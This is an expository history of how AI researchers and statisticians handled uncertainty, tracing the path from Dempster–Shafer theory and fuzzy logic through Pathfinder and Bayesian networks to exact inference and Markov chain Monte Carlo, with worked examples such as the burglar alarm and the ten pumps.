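Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory of evidence that lets an expert support a group of hypotheses without dividing the support among its members. Suppose the possible diseases are A, B, C and D. One test gives support of 0.6 to "A or B" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, and another gives 0.5 to "B or C" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Multiplying the values from the two tests gives 0.3 to B alone, 0.3 to "A or B", 0.2 to "B or C", and 0.2 uncommitted. The uncommitted part represents ignorance, so the theory doesn't need the uniform prior that Fisher and the nineteenth-century critics had attacked. But an expert may have to assign support to any of the 2ⁿ − 1 groups of n diseases, so the number of values in the full theory can still grow exponentially. Heckerman and colleagues report that many AI researchers adopted special cases of the theory because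 they thought probability intractable. One of these cases later turned out to be equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios.

Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in the 1960s, deals with vague words rather than uncertain facts. A man of 1.80 metres might belong to the category "tall" to degree 0.7, even though nobody is uncertain about his height. Heckerman and colleagues considered fuzzy methods for Pathfinder, a program they began in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases, and found that the experts disagreed about the words. One expert called a type of cell "rare" if a section of tissue held one to five of them, while another used the word for one to ten. When the researchers asked four experts to agree on exact definitions, they did so without much difficulty. That removed the vagueness but left the uncertainty about the disease, which fuzzy logic was not designed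 to measure.

### The same judgments under different rules

The Pathfinder group programmed more than one of these schemes, so they could compare them directly. They began with logical rules but gave them up, partly because the program kept asking questions irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration. They then used a version of Dempster–Shafer theory, and its diagnoses satisfied their expert, Bharat Nathwani. They had given probability a low priority because they thought the simple-Bayes assumptions were too crude.

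They then noticed that they could read Nathwani's existing judgments as probabilities. Without telling him, they switched the program to simple Bayes, giving every disease the same prior. After a few cases he exclaimed that its diagnoses had improved significantly. A formal study some years later found that simple Bayes agreed with the expert more often than the Dempster–Shafer version or certainty factors.

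The study covered one field of medicine, where patients rarely have two diseases at once, so it could not show that simple Bayes would perform best everywhere. It does count against the claim that the alternatives were closer to how experts think. Heckerman and colleagues knew of no psychological study that supported that claim.

### Cheeseman's defence

Peter Cheeseman made the general case for returning to probability in a 1985 conference paper, *In Defense of Probability*. He argued that the many schemes AI researchers had invented for handling uncertainty were unnecessary, and that most of their objections to probability came from misunderstanding it. He thought the chief mistake was to define a probability as a frequency. Under that definition, a program can use a probability only where someone has counted cases, and McCarthy and Hayes would be right that the numbers are usually missing.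 If a probability is instead a measure of belief given the available information, an expert can always state one, and later data can correct it.

This explains where a single number would come from, but it does not help with a billion of them, and an expert's stated beliefs may still be wrong or inconsistent. Not all builders of diagnostic programs had made the mistake that Cheeseman described, since Warner's group had filled the gaps in its table with estimates in 1961.

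Many AI researchers had nevertheless absorbed the frequentist definition of probability without studying the frequentist theory of inference. Henrion and colleagues describe a common belief that probabilistic methods work only with large amounts of data, and blame it on introductory courses, which rarely explain that there is another view of probability. The long-run error rates of Neyman and Pearson, which mattered so much to statisticians, hardly appear in the AI debate. Neither side in AI suggested using p-values for problems such as diagnosing a single patient.

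Statistics and AI shared the problem of priors. Statisticians asked whether a prior could be objective, while AI researchers asked whether an expert could state one reliably. MYCIN was popular partly because it required no priors. Efron's point about ease of use has a close parallel in rule-based systems, which let a programmer add knowledge one piece at a time.

Bayesian statisticians in the 1970s could usually write down the posterior but could not integrate it, whereas AI researchers could not write down the model at all, because it required too many probabilities. The size of the model was a real cause of their giving up probability, by the rough test of whether someone accepts Bayes' theorem in an easy problem and abandons it in a hard one. Gorry had used the theorem successfully before he turned against it. According to Henrion and colleagues, the developers of both MYCIN and PROSPECTOR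 regarded their schemes as approximations to a probabilistic ideal that they thought unattainable.

They thought so partly because they saw only two choices, the full table and simple Bayes. Henrion and colleagues call it a misconception that any Bayesian program must assume a single disease and conditionally independent findings. In the example with 10 diseases and 20 findings, if the patient still has exactly one disease but each finding after the first may also depend on one other finding, the model needs 399 probabilities instead of 209. An expert could state all 399 in a day. Such a model needs a way to record which findings depend on which, and Judea Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles, had been working on one since the early 1980s.

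## Bayesian networks and exact inference, 1982–1993

In the early 1980s Judea Pearl and his student Jin Kim developed models that lie between simple Bayes and the full table of probabilities. Such a model, called a Bayesian network or belief network, records which variables influence each other directly and treats the rest as conditionally independent. It is a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow to each variable from each of its parents, the variables that directly influence it. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Each node has a small table that gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

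### A burglar alarm in ten numbers

Kim and Pearl's 1983 paper *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* describes a Mr Holmes, whose neighbour telephones to say that a burglar alarm is ringing near his house. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and on the way home he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away.

The story has five yes/no variables, which have 32 joint states. The 32 probabilities must add up to one, so a full table needs 31 numbers, while the network needs ten. The values below are invented.

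| Variable | Parents | Numbers | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 1 | 0.01 |
| Earthquake | none | 1 | 0.02 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 4 | 0.93 with both, 0.9 with burglary only, 0.3 with earthquake only, 0.01 with neither |
| Neighbour's call | alarm | 2 | 0.8 with alarm, 0.01 without |
| Radio report | earthquake | 2 | 0.9 with earthquake, 0.001 without |

The saving comes from the missing arrows. There is none from burglary to the call, because once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, learning about a burglary would not change the probability that the neighbour calls. The joint probability of any state is the product of one entry from each table:

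P(B, E, A, C, R) = P(B) P(E) P(A | B, E) P(C | A) P(R | E).

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, pointed out that an expert can fill in such tables one at a time and always get a complete and consistent joint distribution, so the contradictions that arose in PROSPECTOR cannot occur. But the number of probabilities needed depends on the order in which the expert adds the variables. If Holmes began with the call and the radio report and worked back to the causes, he would need extra arrows and 15 probabilities. Pearl thought that people agree about the shape of such graphs because they put causes before effects.

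Pearl also argued that a full table misrepresents what people know. People can quickly judge how likely a disease is to cause a certain complication, but they hesitate over the probability of many things happening together. They can also usually tell whether two things are related, even when they are reluctant to give a number. This partly answered McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 objection. Pearl's paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* on Hayes's recommendation.

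A variable with many parents still needs a large table, since ten yes/no parents have 1,024 combinations. Network builders often avoid this with the noisy-OR rule, which assumes that each cause can fail to produce the effect independently of the others. A burglary fails to set off the alarm with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.7. When both happen, both fail with probability 0.07, so the alarm sounds with probability 0.93, as in the table. QMR, the program for general medicine, has about 40,000 links between diseases and findings, or ten diseases per finding on average. In the network version that Henrion and colleagues describe, a finding with ten possible diseases needs 11 numbers, one for each disease and one for all other causes.

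### Summing in a good order

Suppose Holmes wants the probability of a burglary, given the call and the radio report. The direct method multiplies out every joint state that agrees with the evidence. There are eight of these, with four multiplications each, or 32 in total. Moving each sum as far inside the formula as it will go halves the work:

P(B | call, report) ∝ P(B) Σ_E P(E) P(report | E) Σ_A P(A | B, E) P(call | A).

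The calculation starts with the innermost sum.

1. Sum over the alarm. For a burglary without an earthquake, the probability of a call is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.721. The other three cases give 0.745 with both causes, 0.247 with an earthquake only and 0.018 with neither.
2. Sum over the earthquake. The weights are 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for an earthquake and 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098 for none. This gives 0.0141 if there was a burglary and 0.00446 if there was not.
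3. Multiply by the priors, 0.01 and 0.99, and rescale so that the results add up to one. The probability of a burglary is 0.031.

The call alone raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01 to 0.245. The radio report then reduces it to 0.031, because an earthquake accounts for the alarm. Kim and Pearl wrote that the report "explains away" the alarm sound. MYCIN's rules needed special additions to do this, as in the case of peritonitis and ectopic pregnancy, but here it follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

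The saving is much larger in bigger networks. A chain of 30 yes/no variables, each depending only on the one before, has over a billion joint states. Summing out one variable at a time gives the distribution of the last one in 29 steps, each with four multiplications.

The order of the sums affects how much computation is needed. Suppose a disease has 20 yes-or-no findings that are conditionally independent given the disease, and someone wants the probability of one finding. Summing out the disease first leaves a table over all 20 findings, with about a million entries. Summing out the other 19 findings first takes almost no computation, because each finding's probabilities given the disease add up to one.

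### Passing messages

A doctor usually wants the probability of every disease, and computing a separate sum for each would repeat much of the work. In 1982, Pearl's *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* gave a method for computing the probabilities of all the variables together. It worked on trees, in which each variable has at most one parent.

Pearl imagined a small processor at each node that exchanges messages with its neighbours. The message from a child to its parent gives the probability of all the evidence on the child's side, for each value of the parent. The message from a parent to its child gives the probability of each of the parent's values, given all the other evidence. Each node multiplies the information from its parent by the information from its children, then rescales the product to get its posterior distribution.

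When a child node uses its parent's probability, it has to leave out any evidence that it supplied to the parent. In the burglar example, the neighbour's call raises the probability of the alarm from 0.025 to 0.669. If that higher probability were then treated as new support for the call, and the call as new support for the alarm, the call would be counted twice and the probability of the alarm would rise to 0.994. Pearl prevented this by having each child divide its last message out of what it received from its parent.

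New evidence spreads through the tree in a single pass. If the processors run at the same time, the time this takes depends on the length of the longest path in the tree. A yes/no variable with two children needs 16 multiplications per update.

Kim and Pearl extended the method to variables with several parents, in networks where only one path joins any two nodes. The alarm network meets this condition, and the messages that reach the burglary node are the pairs of numbers from the sums above. The work grows in proportion to the number of variables, as long as no variable has too many parents.

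### Why loops break the method

Most real networks have loops, in which two different paths join the same pair of variables. Suppose influenza affects 10% of a clinic's patients. Fever occurs in 90% of those patients and 10% of the others. Cough occurs in the same proportions and is conditionally independent of fever given influenza. A doctor orders an X-ray for every patient who has both symptoms.

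The correct probability of an X-ray is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. In message passing, the X-ray node receives one message from fever and another from cough. Each gives a probability of 0.18, and the node multiplies these probabilities as if the symptoms were independent, which gives 0.032. The messages do not include the information that fever and cough tend to occur in the same patients.

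Bolt and van der Gaag (2006), in *Decisiveness in Loopy Propagation*, call this the convergence error. They also identify a cycling error, in which evidence travels round the loop and a node counts it again as new.

Pearl's own remedy was to fix the value of a variable on the loop. With influenza fixed at "yes", message passing correctly gives 0.81 for the X-ray, and with influenza fixed at "no" it gives 0.01. Weighting the two answers by 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.09. But each yes/no variable that has to be fixed doubles the number of runs, so fixing ten takes 1,024 runs.

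### Clusters

In *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (1988), the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter set out to refute the belief that exact probabilistic methods were not computationally feasible in expert systems. Their method works on networks of any shape. It groups the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, then passes messages between clusters instead of between single variables.

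1. Link every two variables that have a child in common, and ignore the directions of the arrows from then on.
2. Wherever four or more variables form a ring with no link across it, add a link across.
3. Make a cluster of each largest group in which every variable has a link to every other. Join the clusters into a tree, so that any variable in two clusters is also in all the clusters between them.
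4. Multiply each of the network's tables into a cluster that contains all its variables. Then pass messages along the tree, summing out the variables that the next cluster lacks.

In the X-ray example, the first step links fever and cough. The clusters are {influenza, fever, cough} and {fever, cough, X-ray}. Summing out influenza leaves a table of joint probabilities for the two symptoms, with 0.09 for both, 0.09 for fever only, 0.09 for cough only and 0.73 for neither. This table is the message to the other cluster, which then gives the correct probability of 0.09 for the X-ray.

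A cluster of k yes/no variables has a table of 2ᵏ entries, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, not with the size of the network. If a network has 100 yes/no variables and no cluster has more than five, all the tables together have at most 3,200 entries, while the joint distribution has about 10³⁰. But one cluster of 30 variables has a table of over a billion entries, however simple the rest of the network is.

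The method came out of work on electromyography, the electrical testing of muscles and nerves. A Danish team built MUNIN, a network for this field with about 1,000 variables, each with up to seven values. According to Henrion and colleagues, a program called HUGIN could use it to make an exact diagnosis in under five seconds.

Statisticians welcomed the work. In the *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988), the proposer of the vote of thanks called it "an important and positive step" towards expert systems that could genuinely deal with probabilistic information.

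### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, the lymph-node program, provided the fullest test of whether a network was worth the extra work. Simple Bayes had already worked well for Pathfinder's developers and their expert, Bharat Nathwani, but they knew that some findings depended on one another. In certain diseases, for example, a lymph node with abundant follicles (round clumps of cells) is much more likely to have damaged sinuses between the follicles.

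Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared a simple-Bayes version of Pathfinder with a Bayesian network version. Both covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 findings, and assumed that a patient has exactly one disease. The network had over four times as many probabilities, but Nathwani had to state fewer of them because he grouped the diseases that affect a finding in the same way and gave one set of probabilities for each group.

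| | Simple Bayes | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert stated | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours to build | about 48 | about 85 |
| Expert's average rating, 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Best diagnosis matched the expert's, of 53 cases | 47 | 50 |
| Average loss per patient, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The loss measures how much worse off a patient would be with the program's diagnosis than with the expert's. Nathwani's answers about risk implied a value of $20 per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the network was worth about $6,000 more per case. At $400 an hour, the extra work would pay for itself after three cases.

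The comparison has weaknesses. Another pathologist examined the slides and entered the findings. Nathwani's opinion of those findings was the standard for both programs, so neither could have scored better than he did. He rated the programs' answers without knowing which program had produced them, but he had learned more about some findings between building the two versions. In 12 cases he rated the network's answer higher by more than 1.5 points, and dependencies between findings contributed to the difference in eight of them. In five of those eight, the benefit came from the questions he had answered. He could judge a cell's colour better when the question specified the type of cell.

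Heckerman and Nathwani tested the differences with a permutation test, a frequentist method. It gave a significance level of 0.007 for the ratings and 0.08 for the losses, which were zero in most cases and very large in a few.

The network also depended on the expert's judgment being right. Nathwani once said that a certain cluster of cells never occurs in most of the diseases, but later saw it in some of them. Such errors matter because a probability of zero rules out a disease whatever the other evidence.

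Computing time was not a serious problem for Pathfinder, which could make an exact diagnosis in under a second on a personal computer of the time. In *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System*, Suermondt, Cooper and Heckerman explain that the disease variable, with its 63 values, belonged to almost every cluster and made the tables large. They fixed the disease at each value in turn, which split the network into separate pieces, and then updated only the pieces with new evidence. Over 20 cases, this took about half as long on average as clustering alone. Intellipath, a commercial system that grew out of the project, had sold over 250 copies by 1991.

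### Hard in the worst case

Gregory Cooper, one of the researchers on the Pathfinder network, proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

A small puzzle shows why exact inference is hard in general. There are three switches, x, y and z. At least one of x and y must be on, z must be on if x is, and y and z must not both be on. In the corresponding network, each switch is a node that is on with probability one half, each condition has its own node, and a last node represents "all conditions hold". Two of the eight settings satisfy the conditions, so the last node has probability 0.25. If the puzzle had no solution, the probability would be zero. A fast method for computing probabilities in every network would therefore show whether any such puzzle has a solution,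 and mathematicians can turn any problem in NP into one. The difficulty comes from the loops that form when many conditions share the same switches, not from large probability tables, since each node in the puzzle can have a small one.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating posterior probabilities is also NP-hard in general. A method whose error was always smaller than one half could solve a puzzle in which 300 switches must be set to meet a list of conditions. The method is first used to estimate the probability that the first switch is on, given that all the conditions hold. The estimate must be above 0.5 if the switch is on in every solution and below 0.5 if it is off in every solution, so setting the switch to match leaves at least one solution, if there was one to begin with. The same step is repeated for each remaining switch, given the settings already chosen.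 After 300 steps, it is easy to check whether the settings meet the conditions.

Dagum and Luby proved a similar result for methods that use random sampling to estimate probabilities given evidence. Without evidence, a program can quickly get a good estimate by simulating the network many times, from causes to effects, and counting the results. This method is slow when the evidence is improbable, because few simulations agree with it. For example, if only one setting of 30 switches satisfies the conditions, about one simulation in a billion will agree with the evidence.

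Both theorems rule out a fast general method only if P and NP differ, meaning that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. When the theorems appeared, nearly all computer scientists believed this, but nobody had proved it.

The theorems apply to any method that must work on every network, but they do not show how hard inference is on a particular one. Practical networks of the time varied widely.

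| Network | Size | Structure | Exact inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and simple Bayes | any | no loops | time proportional to the number of variables |
| Pathfinder | 63 diseases, over 100 findings | at most six findings in a cluster | under a second |
| MUNIN | about 1,000 variables | some loops | under five seconds |
| QMR's network version | about 4,500 variables | many intersecting loops | apparently out of reach |

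In QMR's network a patient may have several diseases at once. The clustering method links all the diseases that can cause the same finding, and because the diseases' findings overlap, the clusters become enormous. The developers therefore turned to random sampling and to searching for the most probable combinations of diseases. Early tests gave results comparable to those of the original scoring scheme.

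The theorems did not justify a return to certainty factors, which were quick to compute only because they left out most of the interactions that make inference hard.

### Opinion in artificial intelligence

Pearl complained in 1982 that many AI researchers had "accepted the myth" that a respectable model of inexact reasoning must distort or ignore some principles of probability. From 1985, supporters of probability and of other approaches met every year at a workshop on uncertainty in AI, which later became a conference. At the second workshop, in Philadelphia in 1986, Pearl presented an early version of Pearl (1987), which adapts message passing to find the most probable joint explanation of all the evidence. The 1990 meeting still included a session on possibility theory, with papers on fuzzy logic and belief functions.

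Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* brought together the theory of the graphs, the algorithms and the philosophical case for probability. By 1991 programmers could obtain several general tools for building networks, and Charniak (1991) listed uses in language understanding, vision and search.

Some developers switched from rules to networks mid-project. SRI International, where PROSPECTOR had been built, and the Canadian power company Ontario Hydro first used rules and certainty factors in a program to diagnose faults in electric generators. They had difficulties with the rules and converted the program to a network, although they had no experience with probabilistic methods. Henrion and colleagues report that the developers found the network far more natural for representing the experts' knowledge of causes. It had about 1,000 nodes and 1,300 links, so few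 variables had more than one or two parents.

In 1991, Henrion and colleagues wrote that many AI researchers still thought probability was intractable and too limited to express human knowledge. But others had adopted it quickly once Bayesian networks reduced the number of probabilities to assess and the computation needed to use them. Few had to change their minds about priors or the meaning of probability, which statisticians were still disputing.

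Statisticians also took up the new methods. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) reviewed them in *Statistical Science*, using a real medical example. By then Spiegelhalter's group in Cambridge was using the same kind of graph to organise random sampling in a program called BUGS.

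## Sampling replaces integration, 1953–1995

The sampling method in BUGS came from physics. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, found a way to compute averages over hundreds of unknowns by making small random changes to them. Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, generalized the method for statisticians, who almost never used it until around 1990. It then became practical to fit many of the hierarchical models that quadrature and Laplace's approximation could not handle.

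### Moving 224 discs

Metropolis and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, wanted to calculate the pressure of a substance from the forces between its particles. Their test case was a flat square containing 224 hard discs. Each disc has two coordinates, so the average they needed was an integral over 448 dimensions. In physics, each arrangement of the particles has a weight, e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the arrangement, T is the temperature and k is a constant.

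The simplest random method is to scatter the discs at random many times and average the results using these weights. But hard discs cannot overlap, so any arrangement with an overlap has a weight of zero, and in a crowded square nearly every random arrangement has an overlap. Metropolis and colleagues instead built a sequence of arrangements in which each appears in proportion to its weight, so a plain average gives the right answer.

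1. Start with the particles in any arrangement, such as a regular lattice.
2. Shift one particle by a small random amount and calculate the change in energy, ΔE.
3. If the energy falls, keep the new arrangement. If it rises, keep the new arrangement with probability e^(−ΔE/kT), and otherwise put the particle back.
4. Count the present arrangement in the average, whether or not it is new, and go on to the next particle.

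For hard discs, the third step amounts to undoing any move that makes two discs overlap.

A sweep is one attempted move of every disc. Metropolis and his four colleagues discarded the first 16 or so sweeps, to remove the influence of the starting lattice, and averaged over the next 48 to 64. The MANIAC computer took about three minutes per sweep, so each point on the pressure curve took four to five hours. The average error was about 3%. According to *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm*, none of the five used the algorithm again, but other physicists applied it to magnets, polymers and liquids.

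### Why the marginal likelihood cancels

A Bayesian can follow the same steps with prior times likelihood in place of e^(−E/kT). To decide whether to move from θ to θ′, the computer compares their posterior probabilities:

[p(x | θ′) p(θ′) / p(x)] / [p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)] = p(x | θ′) p(θ′) / [p(x | θ) p(θ)].

The marginal likelihood, p(x), divides both the top and the bottom, so it cancels. The computer never has to work out the integral.

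Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, and the product of prior and likelihood is 0.01 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.03 for C. The sum is 0.06, so the posterior probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The Metropolis algorithm estimates these probabilities without computing the sum. At each step it proposes a move to one of the other two diseases, chosen with equal probability. It always accepts a move to a disease with a larger product. It accepts a move to one with a smaller product with probability equal to the smaller product divided by the larger, which is 1/2 from B to A, 1/3 from C to A and 2/3 from C to B.

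Suppose 600 people follow these rules, with 100 at A, 200 at B and 300 at C. Of the 200 at B, half propose A and half of those move, so 50 people go from B to A. Of the 100 at A, half propose B and all of those move, so 50 go from A to B. Similarly, 50 go in each direction between A and C, and 100 in each direction between B and C. The numbers at A, B and C therefore stay the same, and they match the posterior.

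Metropolis and colleagues proved that this balance holds in general. They also showed that the proportions move towards it from any starting point, as long as the moves can eventually reach every state. The table shows this for someone who starts at A.

| Step | Probability of being at A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.344 | 0.500 |
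| 4 | 0.169 | 0.331 | 0.500 |
| Posterior | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

A sequence like this, in which the next state depends only on the present one, is a Markov chain, the first half of the name Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). When a move is rejected, the present state must be counted again. Counting only the accepted moves would give incorrect long-run shares of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375.

### Hastings

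The Metropolis algorithm requires symmetrical proposals, meaning that a move from A to C is proposed as often as a move from C to A. Hastings removed this restriction. Write π(θ) for prior times likelihood and q(θ → θ′) for the probability of proposing θ′ from θ. The move goes ahead with probability

min{1, π(θ′) q(θ′ → θ) / [π(θ) q(θ → θ′)]}.

Suppose the proposal is A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, wherever a person is. A move from C to A then goes ahead with probability (0.01 × 0.2)/(0.03 × 0.5), or 0.133, instead of 1/3, to make up for proposing A more often than C. Of the 300 people at C, 150 propose A and 20 of them move. Of the 100 at A, 20 propose C and all of them move, so the moves between A and C cancel out.

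Hastings also showed that the chain can change one unknown at a time, in a fixed order. He stressed that the method uses only ratios of the target density, so the normalising constant (the marginal likelihood, in a Bayesian problem) does not have to be known. His examples were a Poisson distribution, a normal distribution and random orthogonal matrices, none of which involved a posterior distribution.

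Hastings came to the method for reasons that had little to do with Bayesian inference. According to a biography on probability.ca, he wrote his thesis on Fisher's fiducial argument and gave up the subject after hearing that fiducial probability had been declared dead at a conference session. Back at the University of Toronto, he advised chemists who were using the Metropolis algorithm on systems of particles. Each particle had six coordinates, so a system of 100 particles had 600 dimensions. Hastings recalled that when he learned how easily a Markov chain could sample from a distribution with that many dimensions, he "realised how important this was for Statistics". He published only two more refereed research papers, neither about Markov chains.

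### Why statisticians waited

Robert and Casella (2011), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, suggest that the delay came from a lack of computing power, too little background in Markov chains, and doubts about whether the method was practical. Tanner and Wong dispute the first two reasons. They write that by the mid-1970s a doctorate in statistics normally included a course that covered more than enough Markov chain theory. Departments also had their own computers by 1987, yet the leading Bayesians were still recommending quadrature, importance sampling and Laplace's method.

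The statistician Robert Kass gave more weight to hardware. In a 1997 review that Tanner and Wong quote, he attributed the timing to desktop computers, on which large numbers of researchers could run MCMC in the early 1990s. This explains why the method spread so fast after 1990, but not why so few statisticians tried it in the 1980s. The lack of computers is a good explanation for the 1950s and 1960s, when few statisticians had access to anything like the MANIAC.

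The original paper appeared in a physics journal, which statisticians had little reason to read. A 1964 textbook on Monte Carlo methods by John Hammersley and David Handscomb also described the algorithm, but in a chapter on problems in statistical mechanics rather than the one on general principles, so a statistician could easily have taken it for a physicists' tool. Hastings, however, published in *Biometrika*, one of the main journals of statistics.

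Tanner and Wong think statisticians adopted sampling later than physicists mainly because their problems were different. In physics, a system has many identical parts that interact in the same way, so one simple rule can move any of them. A statistical model has a few parameters of different kinds, and some models have likelihoods that are hard to compute even at a single point. Statisticians first had to find ways to rewrite their models so that each sampling step was easy.

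Even people close to the method underrated it. Julian Besag, a British statistician, studied how the conditional distributions of a joint distribution's parts determine the whole. In 1975 he described a sampler built from those conditionals and judged it "unlikely to be particularly helpful in many other than binary situations". At the 1987 Valencia meeting, Stuart Geman explained how to sample from a posterior with a Markov chain, but called such methods research tools and poor substitutes for efficient algorithms designed for a specific application. Tanner and Wong find no sign in the published discussion that anyone at the meeting saw a wider use for the method.

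Some Bayesians also opposed random sampling on principle, as O'Hagan did in 1987. This opposition can't explain much of the delay, since O'Hagan's paper came out 17 years after Hastings's, and other Bayesians had been using importance sampling since 1978.

The shortage of Bayesians probably mattered more. A statistician who refuses to give θ a probability has no posterior to sample from, and as late as 1979 there were only about 50 Bayesians at the Valencia meeting. Hastings, who saw what the method could do, was not a Bayesian. The dispute over priors helped delay the adoption of the algorithm that later made Bayesian calculation easy. The dispute was not the whole cause, because Hastings had also pointed out uses that need no prior, such as sampling tables of counts with fixed totals.

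### Images and hidden data

As far as Tanner and Wong know, *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images* (Geman and Geman, 1984) was the first paper to propose sampling from a posterior with a Markov chain. Geman and Geman wanted to restore blurred and noisy pictures. They treated the true picture as the unknown, with a prior that made neighbouring pixels likely to be similar, except across an edge. Even a black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, about 10¹²³³.

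With such a prior, the probability that one pixel is black, given all the others, depends only on its neighbours and the recorded data. Suppose each black neighbour doubles the odds that a pixel is black, each white one halves them, and the camera records 20% of pixels wrongly. If a pixel was recorded as white but its four neighbours are all currently black, the neighbours give odds of 16 to 1 for black and the record gives 4 to 1 for white. Together they give 4 to 1 for black, so the computer makes the pixel black with probability 0.8. It updates every pixel in turn this way and repeats the sweep many times.

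Geman and Geman called this procedure the Gibbs sampler because physicists had named distributions of this kind after Josiah Willard Gibbs. It draws each new value directly from the correct conditional distribution, so it needs no accept-or-reject step. They used it to find the most probable picture by gradually lowering a "temperature" that controls how random the changes are. They noted that it could also produce posterior averages, but did not pursue the idea.

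In 1987 Tanner and Wong applied repeated sampling to ordinary statistical models. They called their method data augmentation because it adds unobserved quantities that would make the problem easy if they were known. One of their examples came from genetics, where a count may combine two kinds of offspring that look the same. In an invented version, 70 of 100 plants are tall and 30 are short. A plant is short with probability (1−θ)/2, tall of one kind with probability 1/2, and tall of a second kind with probability θ/2. The two tall kinds look the same.

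If we knew that z of the tall plants were of the second kind, a uniform prior would give θ a Beta(z+1, 31) posterior. If we knew θ, each tall plant would be of the second kind with probability θ/(1+θ). The computer therefore alternates between drawing z and drawing θ. Starting from θ = 0.4, it assigns each tall plant to the second kind with probability 0.286, which gives a z of about 20. If z is 20, it then draws a new θ from Beta(21, 31), uses that to draw a new z, and so on. Over many rounds, the average of θ settles at 0.392, the exact posterior mean.

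The same device works for heavy-tailed distributions. A Student distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, so once the computer has drawn a variance for each observation, the formulas for normal data apply. Statisticians had previously needed quadrature for such models even when there was only one unknown.

Robert and Casella think Tanner and Wong's paper had less influence than it deserved partly because its title suggested that the method was only for missing data. The paper also relied on advanced mathematics that may have put readers off, and its method used a whole collection of draws at every round. Tanner and Wong mentioned that a single draw per round would form a Markov chain, but described this as an extreme case. Carl Morris, a discussant of the paper, pointed out that the "missing data" could be parameters, and wrote out what is now called the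 Gibbs sampler for a hierarchical model.

### Ten pumps

Adrian Smith, who had helped develop the Nottingham quadrature method, and Alan Gelfand brought these ideas together in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities* (Gelfand and Smith, 1990), which showed that the Gibbs sampler works for many standard statistical models. They wrote that its attraction was "conceptual simplicity and ease of implementation" for people who had a computer but no training in numerical analysis. They did not claim that it was faster than an expert using numerical methods.

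One of their examples was a hierarchical model for ten pump systems. Pump j failed sⱼ times in tⱼ thousand hours. Its failures follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate λⱼ, and the ten rates come from a gamma distribution with a shape of 1.8, which Gelfand and Smith had estimated from the data, and an unknown second parameter b. They gave b a vague prior. The model has eleven unknowns, and each has a simple distribution once the others are known:

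- given b, the rate λⱼ has a gamma distribution with mean (1.8 + sⱼ)/(tⱼ + b);
- given the ten rates, b has a gamma distribution with mean 18.1/(1 + λ₁ + … + λ₁₀).

The sampler starts with any value of b, such as 1, and draws the ten rates from their gamma distributions. Pump 9 failed four times in 2,100 hours, so the first draw of its rate, λ₉, comes from a distribution with mean 5.8/3.1, or 1.87. If the ten rates add up to 6.4, the next b comes from a distribution with mean 18.1/7.4, or about 2.4. The sampler then draws the rates again with this b, and continues. After the early sweeps, the values of λ₉ are draws from its posterior, and their average estimates its posterior mean. Nobody has to integrate over b, because the draws of λ₉ come from many different values of b.

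The last column gives the posterior means for five of the pumps.

| Pump | Failures | Thousands of hours | Failures per thousand hours | Posterior mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94.3 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 22 | 10.5 | 2.10 | 1.84 |

As with the coaching programmes, the estimates move towards each other, and those for pumps with little data move most. The estimate for pump 9 drops by a third, while the estimate for pump 10, which had a similar failure rate but was observed for five times as long, drops by an eighth.

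Gelfand and Smith ran ten sweeps from each of 100 separate starts, a total of 11,000 random draws, and the resulting curves were hardly distinguishable from the exact ones. The 1953 run on the MANIAC attempted between about 11,000 and 14,000 moves for each point. Drawing from a gamma distribution is not the same work as moving a disc, but the comparison suggests that a university computer of the 1970s could have handled a problem of this size, and that slow machines were a poor reason for not using small hierarchical models.

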